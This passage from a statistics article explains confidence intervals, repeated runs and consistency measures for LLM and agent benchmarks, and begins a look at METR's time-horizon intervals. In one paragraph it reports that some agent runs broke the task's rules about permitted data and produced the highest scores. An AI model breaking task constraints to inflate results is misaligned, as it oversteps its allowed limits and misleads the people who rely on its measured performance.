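| 100 | 94% / 94% | 93% / 94% | 87% / 95% |
| 500 | 95% / 95% | 94% / 96% | 93% / 96% |

The textbook interval works well for a mid-range score even with 20 items, but is still slightly too narrow with 500 items when the model fails only ten of them on average. The number of items with the rarer result, whether passes or failures, matters more than the size of the benchmark.

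*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, which introduces a Python package called evalstats, warns strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. Its simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 artificial benchmarks for each combination of pass rate and benchmark size. Seven of the twelve rates were at most 10% or at least 90%, which helps explain the paper's alarming figures. A model with a 2% pass rate fails all 15 items of a benchmark in 74% of samples, and the bootstrap interval then runs from 0% to 0%, which excludes the true rate.

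The study also tested the methods on real results. It took models' results on large benchmarks, treated each model's score on the full benchmark as the truth, and drew small random subsets. The data were 15 pairings of a model with a benchmark from a public collection, OpenEval, and new runs of six models on nine benchmarks. The pass/fail results were:

**Coverage of 95% intervals**

| Items | Bootstrap, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Bootstrap, real data | Wilson, real data |
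|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.4% | 95.6% | 85.5% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 79.7% | 95.9% | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.8% | 95.2% | 93.6% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.4% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% | 96.2% |

The bootstrap did much better on the real data, probably because fewer of those scores were close to 0% or 100%. The 69% figure is reasonable for a very hard or nearly solved benchmark, but too pessimistic for a model that passes about half of the items. Even on the real data, a bootstrap interval from 15 items missed the true value almost three times as often as it should.

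Miller's advice to rely on the central limit theorem is therefore sound for the benchmark he analyses, which has thousands of questions, and for a mid-range score on a few hundred items. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the theorem works with thousands of questions, but decline to name a minimum safe size because it depends on the case. The textbook and bootstrap intervals are unreliable below 100 items, or at any size when there are only a handful of passes or failures. Wilson's formula is just as easy to compute and does no worse on large benchmarks, so evaluators with one pass/fail attempt per item have little reason to use anything else.

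This recommendation is harder to apply to repeated runs, because Wilson's formula needs a count of independent passes and failures, while an item attempted four times has a score such as 0.75. Entering every attempt as a separate item would repeat the pooling error described earlier. The evalstats package includes a version of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but its paper leaves validation to future work. The paper's tests on scores that vary continuously between 0 and 1 offer some guidance, because averages over many attempts are more like continuous scores. In those simulations, the bootstrap's coverage rose from 86.2% at 15 items to 94.0% at 100, while a method that first converts the scores to a log-odds scale stayed at about 95% throughout.

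The bootstrap can also be unreliable where no simple formula exists. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. The bootstrap intervals were consistently too narrow on small samples. A Bayesian interval, built from plausible rates for the four possible outcomes (true and false positives and negatives), had close to the stated coverage.

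### Intervals for the gap between two models

Small samples are a bigger problem in paired comparisons, because only the items on which the two models disagree contribute to the gap. Two models that both pass 90 of 100 items may disagree on only six. In the evalstats simulations of pass/fail comparisons, the bootstrap interval contained the true gap 62.9% of the time with 15 items and 88.6% with 100. These simulations included some extremely lopsided cases. On real data, the figures were 83.0% and 95.5%.

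The two studies recommend different replacements. Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian method that allows for correlation between the two models' results. The evalstats study recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds two imaginary items, one that only the first model passes and one that only the second passes, before applying an ordinary formula. Its lowest coverage in any simulated case was 91.7%, compared with 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and it was about 80 times faster to compute. It tends to be too wide, with 99.2% coverage at 15 items. For a small benchmark, either method is clearly better than the paired bootstrap. With thousands of items, Miller's paired formula is adequate.

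### Choosing the best of many on the same items

All these tests assume that the evaluator decided what to measure before seeing the scores, but developers often try many prompts or settings on a benchmark and report the best result. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and their scores on 100 items vary independently. The best of them will score about 69% on average. Its textbook 95% interval will lie entirely above 60% about 40% of the time, so it will contain the true accuracy only about 60% of the time. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse. It is smaller for real prompts tested on the same items, because their scores are correlated, but it doesn't disappear.

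*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* shows how unreliable it can be to choose a prompt by its score on a small sample. A small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets using each of eight prompts. In 43% of 5,000 random draws of 20 tickets, the prompt with the highest score was not the best prompt on the full set.

Eight prompts allow 28 pairwise comparisons, so some 95% intervals are likely to miss the true difference by chance. The Šidák correction raises the confidence level of each interval, here to 99.8%, so that all 28 should be right at once 95% of the time. After the correction, at least one interval still missed in about 90% of draws with the bootstrap, compared with 0.6% with the Bonett–Price method. But with 20 tickets, the corrected intervals ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws, compared with 97% with 80 tickets.

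Widening the intervals between prompts does not correct the winner's own score. The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. Splitting a benchmark in half for this purpose makes the reported interval about 1.4 times as wide. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN that uses the items more efficiently:

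1. Finish the search, fix the shortlist of candidate prompts, and set aside items that the search did not use.
2. Split these items at random into two halves. Score every candidate on the first half and give better candidates more weight.
3. Compute the weighted average of the candidates' scores on the second half.
4. Repeat with other random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

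The confidence interval is computed with a bootstrap that gives each item a random weight instead of resampling items. It accounts for each item's effect on both the choice of candidates and the reported score. It does not account for uncertainty in the search, which might have produced a different shortlist.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with eleven open models, two search methods and four search budgets. Scoring the winner on the same items used to select it gave results that averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's averages were within 0.2 points of the reference value.

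These figures overstate the winner's curse because their reference value is the performance of SIREN's own weighted mixture, not the winner's true accuracy. In that mixture, a candidate that scores 10 points higher gets only about 1.1 times the weight. The mixture is close to a plain average of the shortlist, so the best candidate should beat it even without luck. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the winner's score was off by 0.22 points on average and SIREN's by 0.24, so picking the winner on the evaluation items did little harm on these benchmarks. But in their controlled simulations, the bias grew with the number of candidates, so a long search over a small benchmark remains risky.

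### Real items may not be independent draws

Researchers usually simulate benchmark items as independent, but real items often come in families of related items. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such families and found that even Miller's clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow on small benchmarks. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on real items from GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that makes many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems from the full pool, varying only the number of templates they came from, and checked how often the intervals for one small model contained its score on the whole pool.

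| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of score (points) | Coverage, ordinary 95% interval | Coverage, resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, while the true spread of the scores more than tripled. Coverage in the first row exceeded 95% because each draw used a large share of the available templates, so the scores varied less than the formula assumes.

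Resampling whole templates helps, but only if there are enough of them. Qiu tested this kind of resampling on SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. For 40 tasks drawn from two projects, an interval made by resampling projects covered the full benchmark score only 53% of the time. With a single project the coverage was zero, because every resample contained the same project and the interval had no width. The ordinary interval did better there, at 83%, because results for tasks from the same project were only weakly related.

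Qiu's remedy is to estimate the similarity from other data, such as earlier models' item-level results, and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by

$$\sqrt{1+(V-1)\rho}$$

Here $V$ is the number of problems from each source, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance in problem scores that comes from differences between sources. With ten variants per template and $\rho = 0.74$, the interval becomes 2.8 times as wide. Widening the intervals this way brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for average accuracy on the concentrated GSM-Symbolic samples. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

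Qiu's tests and the evalstats tests on real data treated the score on a larger pool of items from the same benchmark as the true score, and the researchers drew the samples from that pool themselves. Such tests can show whether an interval from 40 SWE-bench tasks contains the score on all 500, but not whether those 500 tasks, which all come from 12 Python projects, are typical of the repairs that a company working in another language needs.

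## Experiments that repeat the same evaluation many times

Repeating an evaluation reduces the uncertainty in a score that comes from random variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. How much each source contributes depends on the model and the benchmark, and evaluators can measure this only by running the same evaluation more than once. Since 2025, several research groups have done so, with 5 to 64 attempts per item.

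### What another run can remove

Let $p_i$ be the model's true success rate on item $i$. A single attempt scores 1 with probability $p_i$ and otherwise 0, so its variance around $p_i$ is $p_i(1-p_i)$, and the average of $R$ independent attempts has $1/R$ of that. The success rates also differ from item to item, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. The average of a randomly drawn item varies for both reasons, which gives the variance between item averages used earlier, $\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w/R$, where $\mu_w$ is the mean of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all items. Averaging $N$ independent items divides the sum by $N$:

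$$\text{Var}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

More items shrink both the between-item variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the within-item variance $\mu_w$. More runs shrink only the second.

Both can be calculated from Table A. The model passed items 6 and 7 on half of its attempts, so $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for each. This underestimates the variance because there are only four attempts, and the usual correction multiplies it by 4/3 to give 0.333. Results on the other eight items never varied, so the average over all ten is $\mu_w = 0.067$. The item averages have a variance of 0.211, and subtracting the run noise of 0.067/4 = 0.017 leaves $\sigma_b^2 = 0.194$.

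The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance between single attempts that comes from differences between items:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \mu_w}$$

The correlation for Table A is 0.74. At a correlation of 1, each item either always passes or always fails, so a second run only reproduces the first. All items have the same success rate when the correlation is 0, and another attempt at an old item then gives as much information as an attempt at a new one.

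The correlation also gives the size of the pooling error described earlier. Treating all $NR$ attempts as independent gives a variance of $(\sigma_b^2+\mu_w)/NR$. For generalized accuracy, the correct variance is $1+(R-1)\rho$ times as large, so the pooled interval is too narrow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(R-1)\rho}$, or 1.8 for Table A. For benchmark accuracy, the correct variance is only $\mu_w/NR$, so the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-\rho}$, or about 2.

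Infinitely many runs would leave a variance of $\sigma_b^2/N$. Compared with a single run, they can therefore reduce the variance by a factor of at most

$$1+\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2} = \frac{1}{\rho}$$

This ceiling is 1.34 for Table A, so infinitely many runs would narrow the interval by $1-1/\sqrt{1.34}$, or 14%. The standard error is 16.2 percentage points with one run, 14.5 with four and 13.9 with infinitely many. A single run on 20 such items would reduce it to 11.4.

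### Sixteen models, five runs each

Zhou and colleagues measured these quantities for all 16 models in their LeetCode experiment, which included 15,840 attempts across a detailed and a minimal prompt. They left two models with inconsistent settings out of the summary figures. With the detailed prompt, the intraclass correlation for the other 14 ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. The median ceiling was 1.34, the same as in Table A, and the highest was 1.71. Unlimited repetition could therefore narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The minimal prompt gave a similar median ceiling of 1.29.

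The ceilings are low because, on average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems, which leaves little variation for repeated runs to average out.

At the median, pooled intervals were 2.05 times too narrow for generalized accuracy and 1.96 times too wide for benchmark accuracy. The two errors are about equal only because there were five runs. With 20 runs at the same correlation, the first factor would grow to nearly 4 and the second would stay at about 2, so each added run makes the pooled interval more misleading about generalized accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues simulated data with a known accuracy, the pooled 95% interval contained the generalized accuracy only 60% to 72% of the time.

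They also ranked the models and used a paired two-level bootstrap to compare each model with the one ranked next to it. Of the 15 adjacent pairs, 12 were too close to separate at the 95% level, including all the pairs in the top three.

### Choosing the number of runs by cost

If new items cost no more than attempts, the variance formula always favours one attempt each at as many items as the budget allows. But a good new item is expensive, because someone has to write it, check it and make sure that it hasn't leaked into training data. Suppose an item costs $c_p$ and an attempt costs $c_g$. A budget $B$ then buys $N = B/(c_p + Rc_g)$ items. Putting this into the variance formula leaves two terms that depend on $R$: $\sigma_b^2 c_g R$, which grows with every run, and $\mu_w c_p/R$, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

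$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu_w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

For Table A, four runs are best if a new item costs about 47 times as much as an attempt. In the LeetCode experiment, five runs are best if that ratio is about 88. Zhou and colleagues say repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, where $R^*$ passes 1. But because runs come in whole numbers, two runs are better than one only when a problem costs more than about seven times as much as an attempt.

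Getting $R$ slightly wrong does little harm. Five runs are best at one particular ratio of the cost of a problem to the cost of a run. If the actual ratio were ten times higher, using five runs anyway would make the interval only 1.3% wider than the optimum. If it were ten times lower, the interval would be 9% wider.

These numbers come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and Zhou and colleagues warn against applying them to other settings. Within-item variance depends on the temperature, and studies of repeated sampling often use 0.6 to 1.0. A benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The experiment covers only single answers, with no tools or multi-step work, and some of the variation between runs may come from the grader, since identical code can get different verdicts under LeetCode's time limits.

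### Thirty runs per configuration

Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, repeated each evaluation 30 times. They tested 12 models with a fixed prompt, and 10 reasoning strategies with one small model, GPT-4.1 Nano. A reasoning strategy is a procedure for using the model, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, or searching through a tree of partial solutions. The six tasks ranged from arithmetic puzzles to sonnets.

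**Median width of the 95% interval (percentage points)**

| Runs | Strategies | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | about 5 | about 5 |
| 10 | 2.28 | 3.19 |
| 30 | 1.70 | 1.85 |

The first ten runs bring most of the improvement. The three-run figure is probably too small, because the bootstrap underestimates the variance by a third with only three runs.

Potatmitis and colleagues resample runs and keep the items fixed, so these widths apply to benchmark accuracy. Their test sets have only 50 to 109 items. A model that scores 50% on 100 items in one run has a 95% interval for generalized accuracy about 20 points wide, and at a correlation of 0.74, additional runs could not narrow it below 17 points. A reader who applies the 1.7-point interval to new problems would overestimate its precision tenfold.

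Even when the test items stay the same, running each system only once can rank two systems in the wrong order. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the best strategy outscored its nearest competitor in only 77% of comparisons between single runs.

They also split the variance of individual attempts across the whole experiment by source. Differences that affected a whole run at once explained about 1%. Roughly a quarter remained after they accounted for the benchmark, the system, the item and how each system did on each item. They call this quarter unexplained, but most of it is presumably within-item variance, which arises when the same system sometimes passes an item and sometimes fails it. Zhou and colleagues' median correlation leaves a similar share, although their total variance excludes differences between systems or benchmarks.

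The usual remedies had little effect on the variation. For a subset of strategies, scores at temperature zero varied about as much as at 0.7, and in some cases more. Better prompts and answer parsing raised the average scores but barely changed the interval widths. But on one arithmetic puzzle, replacing the model's own judgement of partial solutions with an exact checker reduced the variation, because errors in that judgement had been sending the search in different directions.

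### Agents

Agents take many steps, so two attempts at the same question have many chances to diverge. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave models with web search 64 attempts at each question in GAIA and at each of 50 questions from FRAMES. GAIA requires browsing and handling files, while FRAMES requires combining facts from several documents.

| Model with web search | Questions | Accuracy | Intraclass correlation | Most that repetition can narrow the interval |
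|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GAIA, easiest | 62.3% | 0.77 | 12% |
| GPT-4o | GAIA, hardest | 6.6% | 0.30 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, hardest | 44.2% | 0.63 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 30% |

The last column follows from the ceiling formula. Agents' results can vary much more between runs than those of the models in the LeetCode experiment, so extra runs are more useful for agents.

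Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation as a measure of consistency, and they interpret GPT-5's higher value on the hardest GAIA questions as a sign that it is more reliable than GPT-4o. That interpretation is doubtful because the correlation measures the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions, not how much results vary between attempts. Their figures imply a within-item variance of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from one attempt to the next. Its correlation is higher because its success rates differ even more between questions. GPT-4o's results vary little mainly because it nearly always fails. Publishing $\mu_w$ next to the correlation would prevent this confusion.

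The paper's recommended formula for the standard error also contains the pooling error. Applied to GPT-4o's 53 easiest GAIA questions, with 64 attempts at each, it would give an interval of plus or minus 1.4 points. The interval in the paper's own results is plus or minus 8.7 points, which matches a calculation from the question averages.

Bjarnason and colleagues have the largest set of repeated runs for coding agents. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each set of ten runs, the highest and lowest scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points, and the largest was 1.8.

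Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores steadier, and it made one model perform much worse. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero in the same scaffold. The standard deviation was 1.0 points at both temperatures. Devstral-2 scored about the same at either setting.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many runs a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

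$$R \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between run scores. At 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A 5-point difference takes two. The calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so it can establish that one agent does better on SWE-bench Verified but not that it would do better on other repairs.

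Run spreads also give a rough estimate of the correlation between runs. Devstral-2's spread of 1.1 points on 500 tasks implies a correlation of about 0.74. For DeepSWE-preview in its own scaffold, which scored 34.4% with a spread of 1.5 points, the correlation is about 0.5. *AgentLens* (2026) found even less stable results on a smaller benchmark. In five runs with a mid-range model, a coding agent passed 15 of 32 test points every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Yet its overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, so the five totals alone would have made the agent look consistent.

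Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, used a benchmark with a single item. They asked agents to improve a program that predicts late flights, and scored each resulting program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They paired three agents with two models and ran each pairing 52 times. Scores from repeated runs of the same pairing typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time, and detecting the differences between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

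Ten of their 312 runs broke the task's rules about which data the program could use, and those ten included the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the gaps between the averages. Rule-breaking runs can therefore inflate the result when a developer reports the best of many runs, even if they barely affect the average.

### Noise that all the runs share

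The variance formula assumes that attempts at an item are independent. Runs on the same computers under the same limits share any effect those conditions have on the score, and averaging can't remove it. Anthropic followed its Terminal-Bench experiment with a similar one on SWE-bench, making ten attempts at each of 227 problems. Providing five times the standard memory raised the score by 1.54 points. This effect is smaller than the 6 points on Terminal-Bench but as large as the typical standard deviation between Bjarnason and colleagues' runs. More runs at either memory setting would have measured the effect more precisely but not removed it.

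Anthropic's engineers advise scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their setups. They also suggest spreading runs over several days and times of day, so that averaging can reduce some of the noise that runs launched together would share.

### Comparisons gain more from repetition

The low ceilings in the LeetCode experiment apply to one model's score. Pairing two models' scores item by item removes much of the between-item variance but none of the noise in their attempts. If $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the true differences between the models' success rates, the variance of the gap is

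$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_d^2 + \frac{\mu_{w,A}+\mu_{w,B}}{R}\right)$$

If two models each have the variances in Table A and their success rates have a correlation of 0.9 across items, $\sigma_d^2$ is only 0.039, while the two within-item variances add up to 0.133. The ceiling rises from 1.34 to 4.4. Compared with one run, four runs narrow the interval for the gap by 35%, and unlimited runs would narrow it by 52%. The best number of runs for a given cost ratio also about triples.

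*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found, across a large collection of real results, that paired comparisons between models usually contain more noise from variation between attempts than from the choice of items. On 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of items was typically less than half of that from the attempts, so averaging enough attempts can cut the variance of a comparison by a factor of more than 5. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, two models with scores near 50% must differ by 11 points to be significantly different if the evaluator runs each model once and does not pair their results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging over many runs reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

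Repeating an evaluation helps most when the models being compared are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. The noise from the choice of tasks was about a sixth of the noise from varying results on the same task. Averaging each task's result over five successive versions of the models raised the gap between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

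Wang also offers a rule of thumb for readers who have only the averages. With one attempt per problem, the standard error of the gap between two models is usually close to the standard error of one model's score, $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/N}$. For 99 problems and a score of 60%, this is 4.9 points, so a gap must reach nearly 10 points to be significant. Adjacent models in Zhou and colleagues' ranking are 3.7 points apart on average. Even if many more runs halved the standard error, the threshold would be 4.8 points, so resolving most of their 12 unresolved pairs would probably require more test problems.

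### Mixed models

An evaluator who has tested many models on the same items can also reduce uncertainty by analysing them together. Keller and colleagues did this for 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual knowledge test. They used generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, such a model treats the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ passes item $i$ as

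$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = a_m + b_i$$

where $a_m$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's easiness. The $b_i$ come from a bell-shaped distribution whose width the analysis estimates from the data. If 20 other models fail an item, a new model's failure on it is weak evidence of low ability, and the analysis takes that into account.

On GPQA-Diamond, this gave nearly the same accuracy estimates as simple averages, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. NIST acknowledges that the gain depends on extra assumptions. The simple form above, for instance, assumes that the items have the same order of difficulty for every model, which wouldn't hold for a model with unusual strengths. Checking such assumptions requires item-level results, so readers who have only the averages can't do it.

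The same analysis separates variance between runs from variance between questions. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question, but more between questions, than on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore reduce uncertainty more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task, although the published averages are the same.

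### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Some users want to know how often an agent succeeds if it gets several tries, or whether it succeeds every time. The first is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, and the second is pass^k, the chance that all *k* pass. If an item has *n* attempts with *c* successes, the estimators that Bjarnason and colleagues use are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

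averaged over items. The denominator counts the ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and the numerators count the picks with no success and with only successes. Item 6 of Table A passed two of four attempts. Of the six possible pairs, one contains two failures and one contains two successes, so pass@2 is 5/6 and pass^2 is 1/6. Simply squaring the observed rate of one half would give 1/4 for pass^2, which is too high on average because it counts some attempts twice. The estimators need at least *k* attempts per item.

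The next table compares the model in Table A with the other invented model from the first section, which passes four items three times out of four and six items twice out of four.

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table A | 60% | 67% | 53% | 70% | 50% |
| Other model | 60% | 90% | 30% | 100% | 0% |

For Table A, the difference between pass@1 and pass^2 is 6.7 points, or 0.067, which equals the within-item variance. The two are always equal because pass@1 estimates the mean of $p_i$ and pass^2 estimates the mean of $p_i^2$. With hundreds of items, subtracting the square of pass@1 from pass^2 also gives a good estimate of the between-item variance. Readers can therefore use these two averages to calculate the intraclass correlation, the ceiling and both kinds of interval for independent items, even if the evaluator doesn't release item-level results.

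Without pass@5 and pass^5, readers can badly misjudge how consistently a model solves the same tasks. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in its own scaffold. If every task had the same chance of success, it would be expected to solve about 88% of tasks at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 0.5% in all five (pass^5). Bjarnason and colleagues measured 52.9% and 15.5%. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5%, they measured 76.2% and 49.1%.

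High pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka could, because their agents had a separate evaluation file. Running three attempts and keeping the rule-abiding one that scored best on that file improved the median score on hidden data by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Three attempts were still far too few to rank the agents.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined consistency across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on 165 GAIA tasks and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. Their measure of outcome consistency is

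$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (2\hat{p}_i-1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of attempts passed on item $i$. An item counts 1 if all attempts agree and 0 if they split evenly. Table A scores 0.8 and the other invented model 0.1. The measure equals 1 minus four times the average of $\hat{p}_i(1-\hat{p}_i)$, so it is the within-item variance, uncorrected for the number of attempts, on a reversed scale.

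Consistency was modest for all 15 models, including the newest, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between attempts. The study's overall reliability score combines consistency with robustness (whether results hold up under rephrased instructions, tool failures and changed data formats) and predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results). This score improved moderately on τ-bench over two years and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose considerably.

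The consistency result needs careful interpretation. With five attempts, an agent with a 50% chance of passing each item would score about 0.2 instead of 0. The measure also partly depends on accuracy, although the paper intends it to be independent. An agent with a 95% chance on every item scores at least 0.81, while one with a 50% chance scores close to the minimum, even though neither handles any item more dependably than the others. The evidence also comes from only one scaffold per benchmark. The airline benchmark had only 26 tasks, because Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the original 50 in which other researchers had found errors.

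Researchers at Princeton explain in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that when an agent always fails the same tasks, its operator can identify them and route them to a person. The operator has to check everything if the failures change from run to run.

### When to buy runs and when to buy items

An evaluator who wants to estimate one model's generalized accuracy, and can easily get more items, is better off adding items than repeating attempts on the same ones. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with a budget of 400 attempts and a between-item variance five times the within-item variance. Four attempts at each of 100 items give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 items. One attempt at each of 400 items would nearly halve that lower standard error.

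That advice no longer applies when the evaluator has used every item, as with the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* describes this situation for 200 MMLU questions, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Once all 200 were in use, the best next step was to try a differently worded prompt rather than repeat the same one, because this averages out the effect of the wording as well as the noise between attempts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) identifies another component of variance when AI judges do the marking, a judge's tendency to favour particular systems, which only additional judges can reduce.

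Additional runs are the better way to make an estimate of benchmark accuracy more precise, because only within-item variance affects its precision, and the evaluator can concentrate attempts on the items that vary. *Position* (2025) proposes attempting every item a few times, then dividing the remaining attempts in proportion to each item's observed standard deviation. In Table A, all the extra attempts would go to items 6 and 7. However, an item with a true success rate of 90% can easily pass its first four attempts and then get no more, so it is sensible to set a minimum number of attempts for every item. The final score must also weight the items equally, or the unstable ones will dominate it.

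Comparing similar models, especially two versions of the same model, also justifies several runs, and estimating pass^k requires them. For agents, the number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected. On SWE-bench Verified, two runs of each model may be enough to detect a 5-point difference, while a 1-point difference takes dozens.

An evaluator who plans to run each item only once should still repeat a sample of them. One attempt per item gives a valid confidence interval for generalized accuracy, but not for benchmark accuracy, the correlation or the ceiling. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs. When they estimated the ceiling from such a pilot on half of their problems and checked it against the other half, the average error was 0.18 to 0.27, compared with 0.16 when they used all five runs. The median ceiling was 1.34, so a pilot is only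 accurate enough to show whether more runs could bring a small improvement or a large one.

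## A case in full: the confidence intervals on METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The resulting chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). Each point on the chart has a bootstrap confidence interval, which is often very wide. METR publishes its analysis code and the result of each attempt, so outsiders can check what the intervals cover.

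### From pass rates to a time horizon

Most of the estimates below come from a task set that METR introduced in January 2026, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. It has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. One three-second task is to pick the shell script out of four file names, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work, timed them, and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Each AI model typically makes eight attempts at each task, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as pass or fail.

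METR then fits a curve to each model's results. For a task that takes people a time $t$, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here $h$ is the time horizon, because $p$ is exactly 50% when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that maximise the weighted log-likelihood

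$$\sum_{\text{tasks}} w\,\big[S\log p+(1-S)\log(1-p)\big], \qquad w=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\text{family size}}}$$

where $S$ is the share of attempts that the model passed. The weights stop large families from dominating. A family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average slope at roughly 0.6. A model with that slope and a two-hour horizon should pass 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it passes 80% of the time, would be only 24 minutes.

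An average score alone can't determine both the horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$. When METR extended the method to other benchmarks, the only published result for many of them was an overall percentage, so METR had to assume that the slope was 0.6.

### Resampling families, tasks and attempts

The interval comes from a percentile bootstrap with three levels:

1. Draw 79 families at random, with replacement, from the 79 in the suite.
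2. Within each drawn family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each drawn task, redraw the model's attempts in the same way.
4. Recompute the weights, fit the curve again and record the new $h$.
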